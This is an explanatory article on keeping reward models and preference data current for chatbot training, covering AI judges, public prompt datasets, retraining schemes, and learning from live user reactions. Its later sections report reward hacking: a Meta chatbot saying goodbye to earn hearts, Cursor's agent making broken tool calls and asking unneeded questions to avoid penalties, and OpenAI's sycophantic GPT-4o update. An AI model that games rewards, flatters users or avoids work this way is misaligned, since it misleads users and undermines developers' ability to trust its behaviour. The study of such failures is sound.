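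The developer can reduce the cost by using automatic tests where the outcome is clear and reserving experts for sessions that pass the tests but differ in other ways. The developer can also collect one judgment for each training pair and several only for each test pair. If 900 of the 1,000 pairs are for training and 100 are for testing, and three judges rate each test pair, the batch needs 1,200 judgments instead of the 3,000 needed for three judges on every pair.

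### Labels written by AI models

Language models can judge far more pairs than experts can, and many developers of open models rely on them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of chatbots, collected four responses to each prompt and had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.

Using one fixed version keeps the judge the same, but it also keeps that version's knowledge and standards. A developer who used the same judge on prompts from December 2026 would be relying on a model more than two years old. A company can also withdraw an old model, leaving the developer unable to label new pairs in the same way. The Tülu team had already faced a similar problem with the models that wrote answers, and had to replace some that were no longer accessible.

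*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines AI judgments with human ones. For each new pair, the AI judge receives up to eight human-checked examples and a description of what matters for that kind of request. Updating those examples can bring in newer human preferences without people labeling every pair. The developers also replaced some of the weaker judges as newer models became available.

Replacing the judge can look like a change in users' preferences. To check for this, a developer could have the old and new judges label the same 1,000 pairs. If the judges disagree on 150, people can decide those cases. If people side with the new judge on 100 of them, the new judge is very probably better. If people side with each judge about equally often, replacing the judge would make the batches less comparable without making the labels more accurate.

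A language model judge may rely on outdated knowledge even when the prompt contains newer information. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), language models graded answers against a reference answer and became unreliable when it contradicted what they had learned in training. When the researchers instead supplied references that matched what the models had learned, the models graded almost as accurately as they did with the original references. The models could therefore follow the grading procedure, but often relied on their training instead of the reference.

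*Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o by comparing the model's grades with people's. It also suggests the problem may grow in stronger models such as GPT-5.2, but this rests on broader tests of conflicting information, not on a direct test of GPT-5.2 as a judge. A judge given a report of last week's election, for example, could still mark down an answer that names the winner.

Clear criteria can help, as they did for the judge in *BlindToChange*. The developer should test any AI judge on recent facts before using it to label a batch. An untested judge could add thousands of pairs that teach the reward model to prefer outdated answers.

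An independent check is also important when the same judge is used for several purposes. The Copilot team used a general-purpose model to filter training data, reward the model's suggestions and score most offline tests. If the judge's standards for good code were outdated, the same errors could affect all three, and the tests might wrongly show an improvement. Human judgments on a small recent sample would be more likely to reveal the problem.

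### Public sources of fresh prompts

Outside researchers can't sample a company's traffic, but several public collections contain more recent prompts than the older preference datasets. The table gives each collection's size and the latest known date of its conversations. WildChat's size comes from a comparison in *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), and the figures for compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing chatbots, come from *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

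| Source | Latest conversations | Size | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | After September 2024 | 3.2 million conversations | None |
| Search Arena | May 2025 | 24,069 conversations | 12,652 votes |
| ShareChat | October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | None |
| compar:IA | July 2026 at the latest | 641,277 conversation turns | About 208,000 reactions |

WildChat is by far the largest, and it gave people free chatbot access in return for permission to share their conversations. Its heavy users and repeated templates make it a poor guide to how often people make a particular request, but it is still useful for finding examples of one.

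ShareChat gathers conversations that people published through the sharing links of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Yan and colleagues are still adding new ones, which makes it a promising source for later refreshes. Of the conversations, 72% are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude. They average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, so they include more follow-up requests.

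People don't share a random selection of their chats. Information-seeking makes up 34% of the ChatGPT requests in ShareChat and writing about a tenth, whereas each made up about a fifth of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, according to OpenAI's statistics. ShareChat's conversations are older, which should raise its share of writing, since writing was more common on ChatGPT in 2024. Different classifiers may explain part of the gap. People may also be more willing to publish an interesting answer than a draft of a personal email.

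Search Arena is a section of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Its prompts focus on looking up current facts and making decisions, while those in the site's general section more often involve programming, problem-solving or creative writing. Miroyan and colleagues found that people favored answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the answer. A reward model trained on these votes could therefore learn to reward unnecessary citations. By December 2026 the newest prompts were nearly 19 months old, which matters especially for questions about current events.

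The compar:IA release has the most recent prompts and the most judgments of the four, but it serves mainly French speakers. *compar:IA* (2026) explains that its license allows responses from proprietary models, and from some models with downloadable weights, to be used for analysis and evaluation but not for training. Developers could still test an old reward model on the votes. To create training pairs, they could take the prompts, have the current policy write new answers and ask French-speaking annotators to compare them.

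## Retraining on new and old data

When a developer collects a new batch of preference pairs, they have to decide how much the old ones should count. They can train a new reward model on every pair collected so far, train the existing one further on only the new pairs, or train on all the pairs but give older ones less weight. The best choice depends mainly on whether the old judgments are still right.

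### Training on everything

Meta trained each reward model for its social chat characters on all the preference pairs collected by then. The newer models learned the latest batch without getting noticeably worse on earlier ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes how to train a chatbot on preferences in several rounds, also adds each round's pairs to those from earlier rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared this approach with using less of the old data. They ran four rounds of training on a small chatbot. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model stood in for human judges and picked the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new, smaller reward model on all the pairs so far, on the latest round's pairs alone, or on a constant-size sample drawn from every round, and used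 it to train a new policy. Training on all the pairs produced the best policies, as scored by the larger reward model. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone.

By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as either of the other two, so much of its advantage probably came from quantity. That is still a good reason to use old pairs, which the developer has already paid for. The answers got newer each round, but the simulated judge's standards and the collection of prompts stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports keeping old pairs under response shift, but it provides no evidence about what to do when people's standards change.

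Retraining on all the data collected so far takes more computation each time. If a developer collects 10,000 pairs a month and retrains monthly on everything, the year's training runs process 780,000 pairs in total, compared with 120,000 if each run uses only new pairs. Retraining on all the data once a quarter would cut the total to 300,000.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining old reward models instead of old data, by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the smallest reward models, this was no better than using the latest model alone. With larger ones, averaging the scores worked nearly as well as training on all the pairs by the fourth round. This could help a developer who has to delete old conversations but may keep the models trained on them.

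### Further training and forgetting

Training an existing reward model only on new pairs takes little compute, but it can cause forgetting. Each training step changes the model's parameters to reduce the penalty on the new pairs, and that penalty does not increase if the model starts getting old pairs wrong. For example, after training on a batch made up mostly of agent tasks, a reward model might become less accurate on translation, even though people still prefer the same translations.

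*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting in a policy as the drop in its average score on general benchmarks after preference training. A developer can measure forgetting in a reward model the same way, using its accuracy on held-out pairs from old batches. If that accuracy falls from 74% to 68% after training on new pairs, the measured forgetting is 6 percentage points.

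Continual learning means training a model on new material without losing the old. CPPO, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites, was one of the first continual-learning methods for RLHF. *COPR* (2023) was designed to avoid full retraining whenever new requests or feedback arrived. Without using reinforcement learning, it estimates the best policy for each set of preferences and discourages later training from moving the model too far from earlier policies. It outperformed existing continual-learning methods in the paper's tests.

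A more recent method, *LifeAlign* (2025), concentrates training on preferences that are new to the model or that it is uncertain about, and protects those it has already learned. It did better than earlier methods at retaining old preferences and learning new ones. But it still has to retrain on old data, and the paper lists a version without this step as future work because of privacy concerns. A company that must delete conversations after a year could not rely on it to preserve preferences from older ones.

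*HPSv3++* (2026) applies continual learning to a reward model for generated images, which has to score pictures from newer image generators without becoming less accurate on older ones. At each step, the training program calculates two gradients, which are lists of the parameter changes that would most quickly affect the penalty. One comes from new pairs and the other from old pairs. If the two conflict, meaning that the sum of their products is negative, the program removes the conflicting part of the new gradient:

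g = g_new − (g_new · g_old ÷ |g_old|²) × g_old

Suppose a model has two parameters, the new pairs give a gradient of (3, −1), and the old pairs give (0, 1). The new pairs would move the second parameter in a direction that harms accuracy on the old ones. The formula changes the update to (3, 0), which keeps the useful change to the first parameter and leaves the second alone. The method reduces the compute needed to train on old data, but some of that data must still be kept because every step uses old pairs.

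All these methods are designed to keep a reward model from losing old preferences. That is right when the prompts or answers have changed but the old judgments are still correct. But if users now want short answers where they once wanted long ones, protecting the old preference would keep the reward model out of date. Developers should therefore remove pairs that people would now judge differently before using a continual-learning method.

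### Giving older judgments less weight

Non-Stationary DPO, a method from 2024, deals with changed standards by counting recent judgments more heavily. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which an answer's score can change over time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The aim is to learn the scores that apply now, at time T, from judgments made at earlier times. The method multiplies the usual penalty for each pair by a discount that depends on the pair's age:

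total penalty = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × −log sigmoid(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

Here, s is DPO's implicit score for an answer. The same discount works with an ordinary reward model's scores. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value closer to 1 gives old pairs more influence. When γ is 1, all pairs count equally and the method is standard DPO.

Son and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 in several experiments with 100 time steps. A pair from the latest step has a weight of 1, one about 14 steps older has half that, and one 50 steps older has 0.08. If every step has the same number of pairs, 10,000 pairs are worth about 3,900 equally weighted ones.

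The method assumes that preferences change while the mix of prompts stays the same. Preferences may move gradually or jump, but the theory requires a known limit on their total change and data from every time step. Son and colleagues prove that the policy's expected shortfall then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. The usual rate when preferences stay fixed is n^(−1/2). The guaranteed rate is slower here because it isn't known when or how preferences changed. Halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

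### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues had no record of real preferences changing over several years, so they simulated the change. In one experiment, they took 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and assigned each pair a random time step from 1 to 100. One reward model labeled the preferred answers before a certain step, and another labeled them from that step on. The researchers varied when the switch happened and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. They then trained the chatbot model Llama 2 7B on the pairs and tested it on the second reward model's preferences.

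When preferences changed strongly and late, standard DPO mostly learned the outdated preferences, which made up most of the data. Across this experiment and a similar one using Anthropic's harmlessness data, the discounted method was up to 20 points more accurate. It also did better when preferences changed gradually. In a dataset of survey questions whose answers shifted from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil, it was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the change made little difference. When preferences did not change, discounting did about as well as standard DPO.

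The simulated changes were very large. When the switch came at step 81 and reversed every old choice, 80% of the training labels were wrong by the end. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney decisions, people changed at most about 20% of their answers on average, and some of those reversals were accidental. Even if 80% of a dataset predated a change of that size, only 16% of its labels would be wrong. Son and colleagues report that standard DPO did as well as their method when 70% or fewer of the pairs were affected, so discounting may bring little benefit at the rates of change developers usually face.

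The researchers set γ for the harmlessness data with a formula that used the date of the change, which a developer would not know. The formula gives a γ of about 0.76 for a switch at step 81 and 0.91 for a switch at step 51. Exact tuning may not matter much, though, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

The best discount may also depend on what the developer is training. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) varied how quickly old data lost weight when training groups of cooperating models, on a scale from 0 (only the latest round) to 1 (all rounds equally). Training through a reward model worked best above 0.5 on all four tasks, while training the models directly on the preference pairs worked best between 0 and 0.2 on most of them. The researchers suggest that a reward model needs more varied data, while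 direct training benefits more from data concentrated on good answers. Son and colleagues used direct training in their simulations, so a developer with a separate reward model should probably start with a milder discount than theirs.

An exponential discount also keeps lowering the weight of older judgments after preferences have settled. *PEARL* (2026), which studies how to forget outdated preferences when only some users have changed, argues that people's preferences usually change rapidly for a period and then settle. It doesn't test this claim on real users. If standards changed in March and have been stable since, a judgment from April is as good as one from December, but a monthly γ of 0.8 would reduce the April judgment's weight to about a sixth of the December one's. When the date of a change is known, it would waste less data to discount only the earlier pairs.

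Discounting older judgments also depends on the newest ones being the best, which they aren't if people have simply grown tired of judging. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when preferences have really changed, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the changes are random.

### Why discounting by age wastes data when only prompts change

If people still prefer the same answers and only the mix of requests has changed, an old judgment about a translation is as useful as a new one, but discounting by age still reduces its weight. Discounting does move the training data toward the current mix, because recent batches contain more of the kinds of requests that have become more common. Weighting by topic does this too, and wastes much less of the old data.

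For example, a developer might have 50,000 pairs that match ChatGPT's topics in July 2024 and 50,000 that match its topics in September 2026. The table compares weighting all the pairs by topic with reducing every old pair's weight to 0.1. The last two columns give the effective sample size.

| Method | Technical help's share of training | All topics | Technical help alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by topic | 4.6% | 93,000 | 9,050 |
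| Discounting old pairs | 5.4% | 60,000 | 3,700 |

Both methods bring technical help's share of the data close to 4.6%, its current share of messages. But discounting cuts the effective amount of data on technical help by more than half, because 6,750 of the 9,050 pairs are old. Topics that have become less common lose the most, since most of their pairs date from when they were common.

A developer can use both kinds of weight if standards have changed for only some topics. If repeat judgments show that people now want shorter explanations with their code but still judge translations the same way, the developer should reduce the weight of old coding pairs and leave old translation pairs as they are.

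### Updating the policy

An updated reward model affects users only once the developer trains a policy with it. This training can start from an earlier model or continue from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart each round from the same supervised model, which had learned from example answers before any reinforcement learning. Continuing from the latest policy kept the progress of earlier rounds but also their mistakes. Once a policy had learned to get high scores for poor answers, further training with a better reward model often did not correct it. Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because each round has to repeat the same early progress.

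A policy can also lose earlier abilities when it is retrained on new data. Meta includes training data from Llama 3.1 alongside its own conversations so that its characters keep their general abilities. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer old prompts again, keeps the highest-scoring answers and mixes them with the new training data. The model already assigns these answers a high probability, so training on them changes it only slightly and keeps it close to its previous behavior.

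Replay can also reduce forgetting during reinforcement learning. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), training on past successful attempts reduced lasting losses in seven of eight settings. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects old prompts for replay if training on them had most strongly shifted the model toward correct answers and away from wrong ones. This method assumes each answer is either right or wrong. In open-ended chat, a reward model would have to identify which old answers were good, and an outdated reward model could preserve answers that people no longer like.

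The choice of prompts matters too. Nie and colleagues took one version of Meta's social chatbot and trained two copies of it with reinforcement learning, one on near-policy prompts, taken from conversations with the latest deployed model, and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on randomly assigned users, the copy trained on near-policy prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth than the other copy.

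Breadth is the average share of periods during the test in which a user engaged with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Both results are relative changes, so if users had engaged on 30% of days, a 1.6% increase would raise that to about 30.5%. If active users had sent 50 messages a week, a 10.6% increase would mean about five more.

Depth can rise when light users leave, even if nobody uses the chatbot more. That is unlikely to explain the increase here, because breadth includes everyone and it rose too. However, Meta doesn't say exactly what it counts as engagement, how old the older prompts were or how uncertain the two results are.

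The test also can't show why newer prompts worked better. Each prompt in this training is a conversation so far, and the policy writes only the next response, so older prompts contain replies from older chatbots as well as older user requests. Nie and colleagues argue that training works best on situations close to those the current policy creates, which would make the chatbot replies in a prompt important. Changes in what users wanted, or in features such as image generation, could also have contributed. Either way, the result supports refreshing the prompts used for reinforcement learning as well as the preference pairs.

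### More engagement does not mean better answers

A person may send three more messages after a confusing answer but leave after a clear one. Engagement is more relevant to a product meant for social conversation, but even there it can increase for reasons unrelated to quality. Version 11 of Meta's chatbot raised engagement depth by 18.2%, one of the largest gains after launch. Its emoji use also rose sharply, and Meta later reduced it because heavy use seemed formulaic and insincere.

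Optimizing a model for social chat can also weaken its other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult math problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. It scored 66.6% on a test of basic Python programming, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model. These losses may come from any part of the training, so they can't be attributed solely to optimizing for engagement. Some measures of quality improved over the same period. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7. A developer who uses engagement to choose between models should therefore track accuracy and other qualities separately.

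### Version 12 and Meta's limit on reward-model scores

A reward model can mislead a developer even when it is only weeks old, as it did when Meta's version 12 failed. Before release, Meta compares a new version's responses with the previous version's and counts how often the reward model scores the new ones higher. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic. When Meta tested it on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed (+0.05%).

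Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model could not score reliably. Because the same kind of reward model had guided the training, a high win rate partly measures how well training raised that kind of model's scores. Penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point keeps the update smaller, which can limit the damage until new judgments arrive, but it does not make an outdated reward model more accurate. Only new judgments can show whether people prefer the responses.

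Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the upper limit, and treats a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The evidence for these exact numbers is weak because they are based mainly on one clear failure, and Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce emojis. A version that really was much better could also exceed 65%. Other developers would do better to compare their own past win rates with what happened when users tried each version than to copy Meta's threshold.

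### Training on each new year's tasks

Frequent retraining can keep improving a policy on the latest tasks without preparing it for the next ones. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a small artificial example of this. They put a label, from "Year: 2024" to "Year: 2027", in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. The type of question was the same for every label, so a model that could answer the questions for one year was capable of answering them for any other.

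The researchers first trained a language model on example responses. Of these examples, 80% showed a model answering questions labeled 2024 and refusing later ones, 15% showed it answering questions up to 2025, and 5% showed it answering questions up to 2026. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, first to 2025 questions and then to 2026 questions.

| Stage | Most common behavior | Share of responses | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
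|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial training | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 questions | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 questions | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round of retraining fixed performance on questions from the year it covered but left performance on 2027 questions at zero. On 2025 questions, the model could earn the same reward whether it had learned to answer questions up to 2025 or up to 2026. But the 2025 behavior was more common at the start, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove for a simplified model that training widens such a lead when two behaviors earn equal rewards. The retrained model therefore shifted mainly to answering questions up to 2025, which would fail on 2026 questions.

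The researchers deliberately gave the model no behavior that answered 2027 questions. Training could still have taught the model to ignore the labels, but it didn't. This is a weak test of what an ordinary chatbot would do, because the model was small, the labels were explicit, and each response named the behavior it followed. The experiment shows only that a model can do well on the newest training tasks and still fail completely on later ones, even when it has the ability to do them. It doesn't suggest that chatbots normally learn to refuse requests from after a certain year.

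Real prompts rarely begin with a year, but they contain dates, product names and news that can reveal when they were written. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing such clues from training tasks where possible. A developer can also check whether a policy is influenced by the date by changing only the date in a prompt whose correct answer doesn't depend on it, and comparing the responses. Artificial dates can't reproduce requests that nobody has made yet, so the developer should also test each policy on prompts that arrived after its training data ended.

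## Learning from users' reactions in live products

A batch of paid judgments starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete, but people using a live product keep reacting to its answers. They rate answers, ask for another version, correct mistakes, keep or delete suggested code, and continue or leave the conversation. These reactions always concern recent prompts and the deployed model's answers, so they reflect both covariate shift and response shift without paid comparisons. They also reflect current standards, at least among the people who react. But most reactions concern a single answer, so the developer has to work out what each one means.

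### What each reaction measures

| Reaction | What it measures | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or a heart | How someone felt about an answer at that moment | The great majority, who rarely rate anything |
| Asking for another answer to the same prompt | Dissatisfaction, or curiosity about alternatives | People who rephrase the request or leave |
| A correction in the next message | A fault that the user noticed | Unnoticed mistakes, and people who fix the answer themselves |
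| Accepting or rejecting code | Whether a suggestion looked useful | Bugs that appear later, and code the model never suggested |
| Continuing the conversation | Interest, or a problem that is still unsolved | People who got what they needed from the first answer |

Users very rarely rate messages. On Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, they give a heart to about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If everyone reacted at that rate, the chance of leaving at least one heart would be 0.2% for someone who received two answers and 39% for someone who received 500. Newcomers therefore have very little influence on this signal.

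Corrections are much more common, but estimates depend on what counts as one. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used WildChat, but counted any refinement or clarification of a request as feedback. By that definition, about 36% of follow-ups retried the request with feedback, and another 7% repeated it without adding anything.

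### Five signals tested at Meta

If a model can learn to predict users' reactions, nobody has to interpret them by hand. For Meta's social characters, Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how likely a response was to lead to each of five reactions: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a written comment. The data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and Meta kept only the classifiers for continued conversation and thumbs up, which gave the most consistent results. In a small study, both classifiers ranked chatbot versions in largely the same order as the reward model trained on paid comparisons.

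Meta uses these two classifiers only to help select training examples. The chatbot writes several responses to a recent prompt, and the classifiers' scores contribute to ranking them. The top-ranked response becomes an example for supervised training. This method is called rejection sampling. A biased classifier can do some harm, but it only affects the choice among responses that existing models write. In reinforcement learning, thousands of updates would push the chatbot toward whatever the classifier scored highest.

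Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the classifiers unsafe for that purpose:

- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and then give a thumbs up to the final answer, so the classifier favors long answers over useful questions.
- Ratings tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier favors flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, so the classifier can predict ratings from the topic alone.
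- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the predicted rating of the latest response.

The topic bias can make a classifier look accurate even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60% for image requests. A classifier that recognized only the topic would predict ratings better than chance, but it would give every answer to a given prompt the same score.

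### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta did train a chatbot directly on one of the signals it rejected for its characters. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts whether an answer from Meta AI will receive a heart. They tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The model's average score for each version closely predicted how much the rate of hearts changed when real users tried that version, with a correlation of 0.95.

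The researchers then trained three versions with reinforcement learning and randomly assigned users to them. Training used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety in all three versions, but different weights for hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
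| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The extra 280 came from changes in how the chatbot answered all users. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear.

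Hearts are somewhat related to lasting satisfaction. New users who hearted a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy talking to chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

### Cursor's live training

Code editors get more frequent reactions than chatbots. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or ignore each suggestion as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained the model on these choices in 2025. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

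0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This simple rule would give more reward for a closing bracket that 95% of people accept than for a whole function that 50% accept. Cursor's actual reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

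Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works on longer tasks, so its training uses reactions such as whether an edit stays in the project. Jackson and colleagues report that, in tests on users, live training raised the measure of edits that persisted by 2.28% and lowered dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Response delay also fell by 10.3%, which could have made users less dissatisfied even if the code was no better.

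Two faults in Composer's reward also emerged during training. One was that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other fault was that Composer could avoid any penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. If an edit has a 30% chance of earning 1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, its expected reward is −0.4, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, and neither reward measured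 whether a question was necessary.

A fast cycle can correct such faults soon, but only if users react quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Cursor would then have fewer reactions to learn from, though each would concern a finished piece of work.

### Training on real conversations

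Researchers outside these companies have tested whether ordinary chat logs can replace paid comparisons. Peng and colleagues sorted follow-up messages in WildChat into levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They discarded the unclear ones and trained reward models on the remaining 186,000 examples. The table compares the larger of their two models with reward models trained on preference pairs.

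| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Human preferences (PPE benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 49.3% | 62.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% |

WildReward did worse on the older general benchmark but much better on the Hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It was trained from Qwen3, which is newer than Llama 3.1, and this could explain some of the advantage. But the standard reward model in *DynaCF*, also trained from Qwen3, scored 41.3% on the Hard pairs, compared with 68.6% for the WildReward model of the same size. The training methods differed too, so this only suggests that training on users' complaints makes a reward model rely less on style.

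Users also complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, which can lead to the refusal being mislabeled as a bad response. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data, and this had a large effect on how the smaller reward model treated refusals. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was right, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where answering was right.

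The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when they used ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. These gains required scoring new answers throughout training. When the model generated all its answers before training, the average reached only 58.6%.

Jin and colleagues turned users' corrections into preference pairs. When a user asked for a change, a language model rewrote the earlier answer, and the rewrite became the preferred answer. On a test that simulated users' judgments, the resulting policy beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a policy trained on rewrites made without the user's message. On AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, the first policy scored 35.2% and the second 34.7%, so the corrections seem to have helped mostly with what those particular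 users wanted.

The method depended heavily on filtering. Training improved the simulated user score by 23.4 points with the filter, but only 2.5 points without it. The filter used a conventional reward model from 2024 to discard rewrites that the model scored below the original answers. This is a serious limitation for keeping preference data current, because an outdated reward model could discard the corrections that show how standards have changed.

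Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the reward model altogether. Their method compares how probable each token of an answer was before and after the model sees the user's next message:

credit for a token = log P(token, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(token, given the conversation)

A chatbot might start with a long preamble, and the user might reply, "Just the number, please." If including this reply in the model's input lowers the probability of the preamble's first word from 40% to 10%, the word's credit is −1.39, and training makes that word less likely next time. After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on difficult technical prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

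Results in this research are often mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. All these experiments used fixed collections of conversations, and Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The experiments show that users' reactions contain useful information, but they didn't test whether learning from those reactions continually keeps a chatbot up to date.

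### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

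OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI does not say how much of the shift in behavior came from the ratings alone.

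Adding a reward can have this effect. For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main reward and ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both sets of scores stay the same, but the flattering answer now scores higher overall because ratings have more weight. Newer ratings would not help if people still enjoyed flattery. A user who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic answer today and regret following it six months later. The rating accurately records the user's reaction to the latest model, but not how the answer works out for the user. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully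 considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Those results included thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval with flattery would do well on that part of the test.

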